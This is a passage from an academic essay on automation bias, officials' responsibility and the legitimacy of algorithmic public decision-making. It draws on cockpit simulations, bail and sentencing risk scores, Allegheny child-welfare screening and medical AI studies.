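Since there are only two possible answers, the official and the system disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong. This happens in 190 + 40 = 230 cases, and the system is right in 190 of them, or about 83 per cent. If the official always follows her own judgment, she gets 800 cases right. If she tosses a coin whenever they disagree, she can expect to get 760 + 115 = 875 right. If she always defers to the system, she gets 950 right, which is the best she can do if she can't tell in which disagreements she is right.

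But in 40 cases she had the right answer and acted against it. In each of these, she may have refused a benefit to someone she had correctly thought was entitled to it.

She may not have lost any autonomy, since she follows the rule "always defer" for a reason she can state and check. A patient who accepts a surgeon's advice because the surgeon knows more is still thinking for himself, and someone who ignored these figures out of pride would hardly be more autonomous.

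On the other hand, once she has adopted the rule, her opinion of a case doesn't affect the decision. All 1,000 decisions would be the same if she never opened a file. Her only justification is that the system is right more often than she is. This is a sensible defence of the rule, but she would have to give it both to the 950 people whose cases the system got right and to the 50 whose cases it got wrong, and none of them would learn anything from it about their own case.

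So she keeps her autonomy over the rule and gives it up over individual cases. How bad this is depends partly on whether she had any say in the rule and knows the error rates. The Dutch officials who reviewed high-scoring childcare applications received no reasons for the scores. If they also had no figures on how often the scores were right, they couldn't have done this calculation, and would have had much less basis for deferring than she does.

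Whether officials are justified in relying on a system also depends on whom its errors affect. Van den Hoven suggests two conditions that might justify this kind of dependence. The practice must be good at producing true beliefs, by measures such as reliability and speed, and it must operate in a just community, where among other things the inequality benefits those who are worst off. A system that decides 950 of 1,000 cases correctly does well on reliability. But if most of its 50 errors were refusals to people with irregular earnings, it would be much harder to defend as just.

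The case for always deferring holds only if the official cannot tell when the system is wrong. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 cases concern people who have just changed jobs, and that the system's income data for them are out of date. The system is right in only 70 of these cases, while she is right in 90. If she knows this, she can follow her own judgment in these cases and the system in the other 900, where it is right 880 times. She then gets 90 + 880 = 970 cases right, 20 more than by always deferring. She needs to know where the system tends to fail, but not how it works. Rooksby recommends more training for staff so that they can use their discretion well. Experiments can test whether real officials overrule a system in the right cases.

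Her own judgment can also help reveal a decline in the system's accuracy, even if she never acts on it. If that accuracy fell from 95 to 70 per cent, she and the system would disagree in 380 cases instead of 230, and someone who counted the disagreements would notice the change. An official who has stopped forming an opinion because it never affects the decision can't provide this warning.

### Obeying a computer without good reason

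The official in the illustration has a good reason to defer, but Weggemans is more interested in people who defer without one. His title comes from a British television comedy in which a hospital receptionist tells a man standing in front of her that he is dead, after consulting her computer.

Some of his real examples are not much better. Cyclists in Amsterdam followed their navigation app into a motorway tunnel. One told a reporter that he had seen the red signs and remembered thinking he was not allowed in. In the United States, an airline pilot whose name was on a terrorist watch list had trouble boarding his own plane, although he was authorised to carry a gun in the cockpit. Airline staff also turned away federal air marshals, the armed officers who protect flights, because their names resembled those of suspects.

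Weggemans thinks that trust can't fully explain such behaviour, since people sometimes obey a computer that they believe to be wrong. He calls the missing factor digital authority. Someone with authority gets people to comply without arguing with them or forcing them, and a person who has to do either has lost it, at least for the moment. But argument and force both remain possible. Users assume that good reasons for the output exist somewhere, in the data or in a programmer's head, so they don't ask for them. They may also expect the system to record their refusal or prevent them from continuing.

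Digital authority also depends on the organisation. An agency can give a system authority by requiring staff to consult it, much as a coach gives a player authority by naming them team captain. Weggemans adds that people learn early how to behave in front of experts and officials, and that a computer in a similar role can trigger the same habits. He does not think a computer in an epistemic niche automatically has authority, because people sometimes refuse to follow one.

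These stories count against van den Hoven's idea of a niche as a full explanation, since both the cyclists and the airline staff had other information. They also make Rooksby's defence of rational deference look too generous in some cases. It was not rational to conclude that an air marshal was a terrorist. It may still have been rational for an airline employee to turn him away if she feared for her job, but then she was responding to her employer's rules, not to evidence about him. The stories reached the news because they were absurd, so they show that people sometimes obey computers blindly but not how often.

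### Meta-task responsibility

Van den Hoven does not excuse officials altogether. He starts from the political philosopher Robert Goodin's account of how members of a group share responsibilities. An official with a task responsibility must see to it that something happens, for example that eligible people receive a benefit. She also has a negative task responsibility to see to it that nobody comes to harm in the process. Van den Hoven adds a meta-task responsibility to see to it that conditions allow her to do the task, and to do it without harm.

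This moves much of her responsibility to an earlier time. A police officer may be unable to check a stolen-car entry while she is chasing the car, but she had months before the chase to ask how quickly recovered cars are removed from the register. If she never asked, epistemic enslavement is at best a partial excuse.

Rooksby replies that this asks too much of individuals. She imagines a man who has to feed his dog and takes the bus to the butcher's every Saturday. Some of his meta-task responsibilities concern himself, such as keeping Saturdays free and knowing which bus to take. Others concern the outside world, such as making sure the shop will have meat. Rooksby thinks that even a man acting alone should only have to take reasonable steps to meet the outside responsibilities.

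In a large organisation, the outside world includes the computer system, the people who built it and every colleague the official relies on. She might notice that the system misdescribes the world, for instance because it can't record that an owner has his car back. She is unlikely to find a bug or an effect that appears only when two systems exchange data. If she consults an expert, she can't assess his findings either. Rooksby calls this the Demandingness Problem.

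She adds a political difficulty, the Source of the Error Problem. Information systems contain both what people enter and what programs calculate, and a user often can't tell whether a wrong figure came from a person or a program. A junior official who had to guarantee her information would therefore also have to find out whether her superiors had falsified it.

Rooksby concludes that these wider duties belong first to the group. When several people share a task and one fails to do her part, the others together must see that it gets done, but no particular person has to do it until they decide who. Likewise, an organisation can appoint someone to check its systems or pay for an independent review, so that each employee doesn't have to do so separately. It should aim for good results and fairness when dividing the work.

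Junior staff keep some responsibility under this scheme. Most are not under pressure all day, so they can use quieter hours to think about how the system behaves and report anything odd. Rooksby wants employers to give them time for this, and suggests internal ombudsmen and anonymous complaints centres for when the group ignores a problem.

She is right about fairness, but her solution has a gap. She admits that it may leave no one in particular accountable for a disaster, and regards this as a separate problem. She also says that her account works best for a group of equals who decide together, and less well where only some members decide. In government agencies, only some members decide. Saying that "the group" must check the system will not help much unless "the group" means the managers who bought the system and set the caseload.

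In *Computer Says No*, Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021) write that staff usually keep the final responsibility for decisions but mostly have no say in whether or how their employer introduces a system. Managers expect them to decide faster than before and also to check suggestions from an algorithm they may only partly understand. Adensamer and colleagues hold that a person can be responsible for the use of such a system only if she has the skills and knowledge to question it. They worry about "responsibility vacuums" in organisations, and with the Vienna Chamber of Labour they developed guidelines and a digital tool for working out who is responsible for what.

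Rooksby's criticism applies less to Van den Hoven than she suggests, since the abstract of *Moral Responsibilities for Systems Development* assigns meta-task responsibility to IT professionals as well as users. His later work also addresses what "meaningful human control" of a system requires.

The 1,000 cases also show why some checks need an organisation. Suppose the agency records the official's answer before she sees the system's, then has someone investigate the 230 disagreements. If the investigations always find the truth, the agency gets 990 cases right and errs only in the ten where the official and the system were both wrong, which nobody had a reason to investigate. A junior official could not set up this procedure herself, because it takes money, staff and the power to delay decisions.

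### Responsibility that disappears by design

If the official is not responsible and a computer can't be, it may seem that nobody is. Schmitz and Bryson call this an "ethics sink" when people overlook the gap in responsibility because they wrongly treat an AI system as able to bear it. In their view, ethics sinks result from decisions about how to design the technology and the institution that uses it, and software does not make them inevitable.

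They argue that AI systems can't be responsible themselves because accountability depends on rewards and penalties that matter to whoever receives them. An official cares about her job and her freedom, and she can't choose to stop caring. A developer can make a program respond to penalties, but the people who operate it can remove this response or delete the program's memory of the penalties. Punishing the program therefore wouldn't assure anyone of how it will behave.

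All the responsibility must therefore rest with people, and Schmitz and Bryson say these people must have both real discretion and something to lose. A person who can lose her job over a decision she had no power to change is in what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". She takes the blame for a system she could not control, as the front of a car takes the force of a crash.

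They propose three rules for agencies. Humans must be clearly and fairly accountable for every decision that AI affects. People must be able to verify that the AI's output is correct and appropriate. Agencies should introduce AI only where it does not prevent them from carrying out the law faithfully or keeping the state stable over the long term.

The rule about verification directly addresses van den Hoven's inscrutability condition. Schmitz and Bryson distinguish between understanding how a system works inside and checking whether it works correctly. For example, if an AI system highlights the points on which two documents disagree, anyone can read the documents and see whether it found the right points, even if nobody can follow its calculations. An official who has time to do this is not in an epistemic niche, however complex the model is.

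Employers choose much of the niche in which an official works. An agency decides how many files a caseworker must finish in a day and whether she can call an expert. A police force could require officers to treat a stolen-car entry as unconfirmed until a colleague has spoken to the owner. To this extent, van den Hoven's argument is a criticism of employers more than of computers. The caseworker has as little control over her employer's choices as over the software.

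But Schmitz and Bryson go too far when they say that this kind of checking is always feasible in a bureaucracy, on the loose assumption that agencies continue to work from laws and produce results that people can read. A claimant can read a letter of refusal without being able to tell whether it is correct.

Risk scores are especially hard to check. If a caseworker sees that a claimant has a score of 82, she can't compare it with anything in his file, because the score describes how often claims like his turn out to be wrong. Her agency can investigate 500 claimants with similar scores and count the errors, and Schmitz and Bryson would accept a check that is right only within a certain range. The count would give her grounds for relying on the scores in general, but she still would not know whether this man's claim was wrong.

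## How officials use automated advice: the experimental and field evidence

Van den Hoven assumes that people who work with a computer system come to believe what it shows them. Psychologists began testing this in the 1990s with students flying simulated aircraft, and researchers have since studied judges, doctors and child-welfare workers. The results are mixed. The students often followed a computer when it contradicted instruments they knew to be accurate, but the child-welfare workers overrode about a third of the warnings their agency called "mandatory".

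Excessive deference of this kind is called automation bias, and it includes two types of error. A caseworker makes an error of commission if she stops a man's benefit because his score is 82, although the payslips in his file show he reported his income correctly. She makes an error of omission if she overlooks a forged payslip and pays the claim because the system gave it a low score.

### Students in a simulated cockpit

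Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who did a simulated flight task with a computer's help to people who did it without. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes in detail an experiment with the same design. Eighty undergraduates, who took part for course credit, each completed eight flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. When a gauge entered its red zone, or the aircraft passed a marked point on the map, the student had to press the right button. There were 100 of these events.

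Half the students also had an automated aid, which announced events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told them that the aid was sometimes wrong but that the other instruments were always right. The aid failed 12 times. It missed six events, and on six others its recommendation contradicted the gauges or the map.

| Events | Students with the aid | Students without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid worked | 83.0 correct | 71.9 correct |
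| 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.4 missed | 0.2 missed |
| 6 on which the aid gave wrong advice | Followed it 3.9 times | Had no advice to follow |
| All 100 | 88.7 correct | 83.7 correct |

The students with the aid missed about 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3 per cent for those without it. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, which counted any response to these events, even pressing the wrong button, as noticing them. When the aid gave wrong advice, the students who had it followed that advice about 65 per cent of the time. Only one of them never followed it, and nearly a quarter followed it all six times.

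Over all 100 events, the students with the aid got five more right than the students without it, but they did worse on the 12 events where the aid failed. In their abstract, Skitka and colleagues write that the students without the aid did better, which is true only of those 12. An airline or a benefits agency that cared only about the total would keep the aid, even though the people whose cases fell among the 12 would have been better off without it.

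The students thought the aid was right about 81 per cent of the time, when it was right 94 per cent of the time. All of them also remembered that the gauges were accurate, so blind faith in the aid does not explain their errors. Skitka considers two other explanations: people may fail to look at the other information, or they may look at it and discount it. A student busy with a joystick may not have looked at the gauge, and so had no contrary evidence when she pressed the button. If she saw the gauge and followed the aid anyway, Rooksby's defence that it is rational to defer to the more reliable source does not apply, because she knew the gauge was more reliable.

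People may check an automated system's advice less thoroughly after it has worked well. Adensamer and colleagues describe a laboratory study in which participants had to spot faulty recommendations from a previously reliable system. All the participants checked less than they should have, and the most complacent followed some of the faulty recommendations.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the cockpit results as a reason for alarm about modern aircraft. The results are weak evidence for that, because the participants were students with no pilot training, using a basic simulator in which they could not crash.

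Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots in simulated flights. Telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of what they had been told, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. But the researchers noticed this only afterwards, and careful people may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Some pilots also remembered seeing warning signs that had never appeared. An official who says she looked through the file before accepting a score may likewise be misremembering.

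In a study of individuals and two-person crews, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that teaching people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not of omission. A possible reason is that trained people check the recommendations they see but have no cue to look for what the system has missed. Crews of two made both kinds of error as often as people working alone, so requiring a second official's approval may add little if both officials are looking at the same screen.

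Alberdi and colleagues (2009) object to the word "over-reliance" because it suggests that the cause is already known and leads employers to prescribe more training or new procedures. When an alerting system does not flag an event, people may miss it for several reasons, and training addresses only some of those reasons. The cockpit figures show that the students acted differently with the aid, but not what they believed.

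### Ignoring a computer that is right

People can also trust a system too little. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, review experiments on "algorithm aversion", the tendency to ignore a tool after seeing it make a mistake. In some of these experiments, people knowingly gave up accuracy for some control over the result.

Whether people rely too much or too little on automated advice seems to depend on the task. Most research on automation bias concerns questions whose answer could be checked at the time, such as whether an instrument is in its red zone. Research on aversion mostly concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. A risk score for a benefit claim shares features of both, because it is a statistical forecast of what an investigator would find in a file that already exists. Findings about how students respond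 to cockpit alarms may therefore not apply to caseworkers using such a score. The same review lends some support to van den Hoven's idea of a niche, since it cites studies in which time pressure and complex tasks made people rely more on automated advice.

Snow's interviews with street-level officials, reported in *From satisficing to artificing*, suggest that they rarely defer to algorithmic tools. The officials most often described combining a tool with their own judgment, which Snow calls "artificing", and next most often ignoring it. But officials who defer without noticing would not report it, and few people like to admit deferring to a computer. Adensamer and colleagues mention research in criminal justice and web journalism in which managers praised new systems while their staff avoided them wherever they could.

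Officials may also accept or reject a model for reasons largely unrelated to its accuracy. For *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support in High-Stakes Public Sector Decision-Making*, Veale, Van Kleek and Binns (2018) interviewed 27 people who built or managed such models in five countries. The head of analytics at a tax department said that people tended to lose faith in a model if it left out their preferred risk indicators, whatever its results.

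A police modeller worked with a system that predicted car accidents. Hardly any of its 40 million records involved a crash, so it could be right almost every time by predicting none. Its accuracy of nearly 100 per cent impressed senior managers, but when it did predict a crash, it was right only one time in five. The overall accuracy is therefore a bad reason for a manager to defer to the system.

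### Advice that confirms a prejudice

An official might follow only the automated recommendations that agree with what she already believes. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) tested for this "selective adherence" and for automation bias in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. They ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the first two with 605 and 904 members of the public and the third with 1,345 civil servants.

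Participants made a decision about teachers using predictions of how well each teacher would perform, together with other evidence that contradicted one of the predictions. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had made the predictions and others that a human expert had. In all three experiments, people were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert.

Skitka and her colleagues compared people who had a computer's advice with people who had no advice, while Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared a computer's advice with a person's. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's result therefore doesn't rule out excessive reliance on computers, since participants may have followed both sources too readily. The result does count against the idea that people find a computer harder to resist than a human authority, and so supports Rooksby's view that relying on a machine is much like relying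 on any other expert.

In the second experiment, the researchers also varied the teacher's apparent ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a minority that people in the Netherlands often stereotype negatively. Again, it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the then-recent childcare benefits affair had made them more alert to discrimination. This is plausible but hard to establish, because there was no earlier test of civil servants for comparison, and they may have differed from the public all along. They were also deciding about invented teachers in a survey, and officials handling many real cases to a deadline may be less careful.

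### Judges with risk scores

American courts offer evidence from decisions with real consequences. A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consult a risk score when setting bail. Release without a cash payment became the default for defendants with low or moderate scores, but a judge could override it by giving a reason.

Alex Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) found that the gap between the jailing rates of Black and white defendants grew after the reform. De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise her two explanations: judges in counties with a larger white population followed the recommendations more often, and judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

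The first explanation can widen a gap even if no judge treats Black and white defendants differently. Suppose a judge in a mostly white county accepts 90 of 100 lenient recommendations, while a judge in a county with many Black residents accepts 60. Even if each judge applies a single standard to everyone in court, white defendants across the state gain more from the reform. The second explanation is closer to selective adherence, because the same judge treats two people with the same score differently.

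In later work on Kentucky, Albright found that a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions more common, even apart from the information in the score. She thinks the recommendation protects judges from blame, because if a defendant they release commits a violent crime, they can point out that they followed it. Judges can defer for this reason without believing that the score is right. This explanation fits Weggemans's account of people who obey computers better than van den Hoven's claim that officials cannot help believing them.

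In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied sentencing in Virginia, where judges received a risk score for some people convicted of crimes. Judges gave longer sentences to defendants with high scores and shorter ones to those with low scores. But the study found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. An early version of the paper also reported that racial disparities grew in the courts that appeared to rely on the scores most.

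The judges tended to depart from the scores by being lenient with young defendants, whom the algorithm scored as high risk because young people reoffend more often. If the only purpose of a sentence is to prevent crime, these overrides were mistakes. But judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider the young less culpable. A 19-year-old can be very likely to reoffend and still deserve a shorter sentence than a 40-year-old who committed the same crime. Whether the overrides improved sentencing therefore depends on what sentences are for, and can't be judged by predictive accuracy alone.

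Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan gave 340 judges a hypothetical case to sentence and varied whether the defendant was poor and whether the file included a risk assessment. The risk information made judges less likely to imprison the better-off defendant and more likely to imprison the poor one. They apparently took the same information as reassurance about one defendant and as a warning about the other.

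Judges followed recommendations selectively before they had risk algorithms. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study from Maryland, where human errors had produced some inconsistent sentencing recommendations. Judges tended to accept errors that favoured violent offenders but discount errors that made the recommended sentence too high.

### Child-welfare workers who saw the wrong scores

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has a telephone hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect, where call workers decide which reports a social worker should investigate. In August 2016 the county began giving call workers a risk score from 1 to 20, computed from public records about everyone connected with the case. One model estimated how likely the child was to be taken from home, and another estimated how likely a further report was. Workers saw the highest score for any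 child in the case. If the removal score was 18 or more, the screen labelled the investigation "mandatory", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

Some of the scores were wrong because a technical fault sometimes made the system enter zero for facts that were in the records. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had seen and done. Their data covered 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, before and after the county introduced the tool. The fault let them study how trained staff responded to false information about real children, which no experimenter could ethically have arranged.

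The workers did use the tool. They sent about 45 per cent of reports for investigation both before and after it was introduced, but they chose different reports. Among reports whose correct score fell in the mandatory range, the share they investigated rose from 58 to 71 per cent.

The officials did not follow the automated advice blindly, though. They investigated 66 per cent of all cases that the screen labelled mandatory, but only 57 per cent of those labelled mandatory by mistake, although nothing on the screen showed which labels were mistaken.

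Workers were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have had a higher score and about 30 per cent of the rest. The two rates would have been the same if workers had relied only on the displayed score. Cases that should have been labelled mandatory were about as likely to be investigated as those correctly labelled, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

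Judging by the outcomes, most of these overrides were sensible. Among investigated cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the agency offered the family services in more than half of those with an underestimated score, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

When the displayed score was too high, workers investigated about as often as they did in other cases with the same score, except in the highest band. Families whose risk the system overstated therefore got less protection from human judgment than children whose risk it understated. Perhaps the workers found it easier to recognise a sign of danger in a call than to be confident that there was none. They may also have feared being blamed if they ignored a high score and a child was later hurt.

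The tool seems to have made investigations somewhat better targeted. The share of investigated cases that led to services or concerned a family that already had an open case rose from 37 to 44 per cent. This rise could reflect the scores, the overrides or both, and the county had no comparison group of workers without the tool. The share of Black children whose cases workers investigated fell slightly, and the share for white children rose slightly. There was no sign that workers' overrides widened racial gaps, as judges' overrides had in Kentucky, or that workers treated high-risk cases differently depending on how poor the neighbourhood was.

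A "wrong" score in this study is one that differs from what the model should have produced. The comparison cannot detect whether the model itself was also wrong about a child. Most of the displayed scores were close to the correct ones.

The workers had evidence and experience that van den Hoven's official lacks. They had heard the call, and they could open the public records from which the system computed its score, which included the facts missing from that calculation. They had also learned to decide without a score, because the tool had been introduced only recently. Since they had this evidence and enough time to examine it, they were not in an epistemic niche.

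### Doctors, language models and loss of skill

Medicine is useful here because doctors are trained professionals and their cases often have a known correct answer. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. Unlike the students with their gauges, the radiologists had no second instrument that they knew to be accurate, and could only compare the suggestion with their own reading of the image. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right in about 20 per cent of cases, those with moderate experience in about 25 per cent and the most experienced in about 46 per cent.

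Language models can explain their recommendations in fluent prose, which may be more persuasive than a number. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested this with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each worked on six written cases and could consult recommendations from a language model. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three cases. These doctors scored about 73 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 85 per cent for those who received sound recommendations.

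The doctors did worse with bad advice than with good advice, but the study had no group without advice, so it cannot show whether they would have done better with none. The training did not fully protect them from bad advice, much as teaching people about automation bias had only partly helped in the simulated cockpit.

An earlier trial found that doctors underused a language model. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors difficult written cases and let half of them use OpenAI's GPT-4. Those with the model scored 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who did not use it. Either the doctors did not know how to get the model's best answers or they did not accept them.

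All three studies used test cases, and the two language models are old. Newer models make fewer mistakes of this kind, but doctors may not find the remaining ones any easier to catch. A diagnosis is also quite different from a decision about whether someone who cares for his mother is "available for work". If a caseworker asks a language model to interpret that phrase, there may be no correct answer to judge her decision against.

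People who often use a system may also become less able to work without it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied this at four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to point out growths during colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and after its introduction. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 per cent to 22.4 per cent.

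The fall is worrying because the doctors were experienced. But the study was observational, so the two groups of patients may have differed, and the doctors may have been busier in the later period. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill. The doctors may have paid less attention without the AI because they had become used to its prompts, which would be easier to reverse than a loss of ability.

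The same question arises about the Allegheny workers, who had learned their job before the scores existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired afterwards would catch as many errors. A newcomer who has always seen a score first may never learn which details in a call are alarming. The agency could test this by hiding the scores on a random sample of cases and comparing new and experienced workers. If the new workers did markedly worse, they would be less able to tell when to override the system, even though they had full authority to do so.

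### Overrides and autonomy

These studies measure how often people agree with a system, how often they overrule it and how accurate they are, but they do not directly measure autonomy. Two caseworkers could each agree with 95 of 100 recommendations even if one reads the file and makes up her mind before looking at the screen, while the other only looks at the screen and signs. Only the first forms her beliefs on grounds that she can assess.

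Accuracy is no better a guide to an official's autonomy, since the official in the 1,000-case example could get 950 right without using her own judgment. Overrides can also mislead, by making an official seem more autonomous than she is. A judge who rejects lenient advice mainly for Black defendants looks independent in the statistics, but she has exercised no autonomy worth protecting if she acts on a prejudice she has never examined. She would also struggle to justify the decision to the defendant, as moral autonomy requires.

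A more revealing experiment would record each official's answer before she sees the advice, include some advice that is wrong, and ask for her reasons afterwards. It would also log which documents she opened, since people can remember checks they never made.

In the weaker of its two forms, Van den Hoven's premise is that officials in a niche depend on the system. The evidence would support this if officials with no other information followed wrong output as often as right output. That result would hardly be surprising, and it would not mean that anything had compelled them.

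The stronger form of the claim is that officials cannot help believing the system. To support it, an experiment would have to find people who still believe the output when they have good evidence against it and time to consider that evidence. The students who followed wrong advice 65 per cent of the time come closest, but they were busy with a joystick, they resisted the advice in the other 35 per cent of cases, and nobody measured what they believed. The Allegheny workers are evidence against the stronger form, as are Virginia's judges, who saw the scores and still sentenced young people leniently.

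We can learn little from either group about an official who sees only the score on the screen and has a few seconds to decide. Researchers could give caseworkers a mixture of right and wrong scores, let half the caseworkers open the files, and vary the time allowed from thirty seconds to ten minutes. If caseworkers with the file and ten minutes caught most of the errors and the rest caught hardly any, van den Hoven would be right about the conditions that make officials dependent. If even these caseworkers caught hardly any, more time and information would not be enough to restore their judgment.

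## Danaher's argument that opaque decisions lack legitimacy

Danaher thinks that public decisions lose legitimacy when people cannot understand them or take part in them. His argument concerns everyone whom the state can force to comply, while van den Hoven's concerns officials. A caseworker might keep all her autonomy and know exactly when to overrule a risk score, but still send a man a refusal that he cannot understand.

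### Hiddenness and opacity

Danaher separates two complaints about government by algorithm. The first is about hiddenness, the covert collection and use of people's data without their consent. People who object to it are defending their privacy and control over personal information. In 2014, for example, the European Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telecoms companies store customer data for up to two years. The second complaint, about opacity, concerns political authority.

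An agency can solve either problem without solving the other. Suppose a benefits office tells a claimant which registers it consults, and he agrees. The office hides nothing about his data from him, but he still cannot understand his score if it depends on several hundred interacting fields. Another office might secretly buy phone records and investigate anyone who spent more than four weeks abroad. A claimant would understand that rule immediately if someone told him about it.

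Danaher thinks privacy has dominated the debate so much that even writers who notice opacity tend to describe it as a privacy problem. The difference matters in practice because a right to see one's own data helps against hiddenness but does little to explain a score.

### What makes a procedure legitimate

A procedure is legitimate if the people using it have the right to make others comply, and competence alone does not give them that right. Calculating everyone's tax perfectly would not entitle an accountant to collect it. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, argue that writers on automated decisions often miss this distinction, asking whether a system is fair or whether the public accepts it instead of why the people who control it are entitled to decide.

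Philosophers disagree about where the entitlement comes from. Pure instrumentalists think it comes only from results, such as less crime or greater well-being. They would choose the system that decides 950 of 1,000 cases correctly over the official who decides 800 correctly, unless the system had other bad effects.

Pure proceduralists reply that nobody can be sure of the ideal outcome in advance, so a procedure needs virtues that do not depend on its results. Habermas, for example, wanted the people affected by a decision to be able to understand what is going on and contribute to it. A proceduralist would want to know whether a claimant can put his side of the case, which the figure of 950 does not measure.

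Danaher takes a mixed view, in which both results and procedure matter. Each pure view has consequences he finds hard to accept. If only results mattered, a court could mistreat witnesses whenever this produced more accurate evidence, and if only procedure mattered, it could hear everyone respectfully and still reach a plainly harmful verdict. He adds that the line between the two is blurred, since one can describe a witness's suffering as a fault in the procedure or as one of its bad outcomes, and the mixed view counts it either way.

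The mixed view gives no way to weigh results against procedure, so it can't settle whether 150 more correct decisions would justify a procedure that no claimant can follow. Danaher has no formula for this, which is one reason he concludes only that opacity threatens legitimacy. An opaque system could still be justified overall if its results were good enough.

### Rule by those who know best

His argument is modelled on one about epistocracy. The American philosopher David Estlund noticed that people who judge government by its results may have to accept this kind of rule, whether they like it or not. As Danaher sets it out, the argument has four steps:

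1. Some outcomes of public decisions are better than others, however people arrive at them, and we should judge the legitimacy of procedures partly by whether they lead to these outcomes.
2. In any society, some people know better than others which outcomes these are.
3. If there are such people, procedures are more likely to be legitimate when they have sole or predominant authority.
4. So procedures are more likely to be legitimate if authority is concentrated in an elite of those who know best.

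Estlund rejects the conclusion by attacking the third step. In *Democratic Authority* he imagines answering an expert with "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" On his account, the state must justify its procedures by reasons accessible to the people who live under them. An economist may be right about interest rates, but that doesn't give her authority over the public if she can't give them reasons they can assess.

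Estlund had in mind a fairly stable group of citizens who are wiser in general. On Lippert-Rasmussen's broader definition, a group may have the advantage even if none of its members does. If three people each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70 per cent of the time, independently of one another, their majority is right about 78 per cent of the time. This is the chance that all three are right (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343) plus the chance that exactly two are (3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.441). A society that deferred to the three would be favouring them for their knowledge as a group, though none of them is an expert.

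Danaher needs the broader definition because software is not a class of wise citizens. Epistocracy can also be opaque in ways that apply to software. Experts may know more than they can put into words, or be unable to make their reasons clear to the public. People may also keep deferring to a group after forgetting the good reasons they first had for trusting it. An agency would be in much the same position if it tested a model carefully and was still using it ten years later, after the staff who ran the tests had left.

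### The argument and the warehouse

Danaher's own argument is shorter than Estlund's:

1. Legitimate decision procedures must allow people to participate in them and comprehend them.
2. Increasing reliance on algocratic systems limits how far people can do either.
3. Reliance on algocratic systems is therefore a threat to legitimate decision procedures.

He illustrates it with Amazon's warehouses. Warehouses have traditionally kept similar things together, such as books with books, so a worker who knows the scheme can find an item unaided. Amazon began using "chaotic storage" in some of its large warehouses. Each item gets a barcode, and the software assigns it to any shelf with room, so a saucepan may lie next to a novel. This reduces waste and moves stock faster, but workers can't find the items in an order unless the software plots a route for them.

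She understands the arrangement's purpose and may well approve of it, but she can't follow how it works, since nobody could keep track of all the barcodes and free shelves. Danaher borrows a phrase from the technology critic Evgeny Morozov, who describes people caught in "invisible barbed wire" made of systems they accepted for the benefits. Danaher fears that governments will adopt software in the same way, beginning with systems that are easy to follow and ending with ones that nobody can understand.

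The warehouse is a good example of dependence but a much weaker example of opacity, because its rule is simple: put each item wherever there is room and record the location. Like a large library catalogue, the software stores more than a person could remember, but people can still understand how it works. Anyone who doubts a record can check the shelf.

If the software sends a warehouse worker to the wrong shelf, she finds out within minutes, whereas a judge who relies on a mistaken risk score may never find out. A defendant also has a claim to an explanation, because the court is about to use force against him and says that it has the right to. The closest thing to the warehouse in government is probably an office whose staff cannot find a citizen's file or income without linked registers. Those staff do depend on the system, but their dependence does not by itself make the reasons for a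 decision incomprehensible.

The warehouse example shows how people come to rely on a system they can't replace, and the claim about legitimacy has to be supported by the two premises.

### How much a citizen has to understand

Hardly anyone understands the whole of any government procedure, so the first premise is plausible only if it requires less than full understanding. An official could tell the man with a score of 82 that the software picks out claims that are likely to be wrong. She could tell him that he scored 82 because he moved house and has an irregular income, and how many points each of these added. Or she could give him the code and the records of 100,000 earlier claims.

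Danaher rejects the first answer as too little, even if the software does pick out such claims. He argues that a state that respects citizens as moral equals cannot coerce them merely on the assurance that its system tends to get good results. They must be able to scrutinise and challenge the factors that produce those results. But he does not ask for extremely fine detail, so his standard falls somewhere near the second answer. That answer would let the man object that moving house is a poor reason to suspect anybody.

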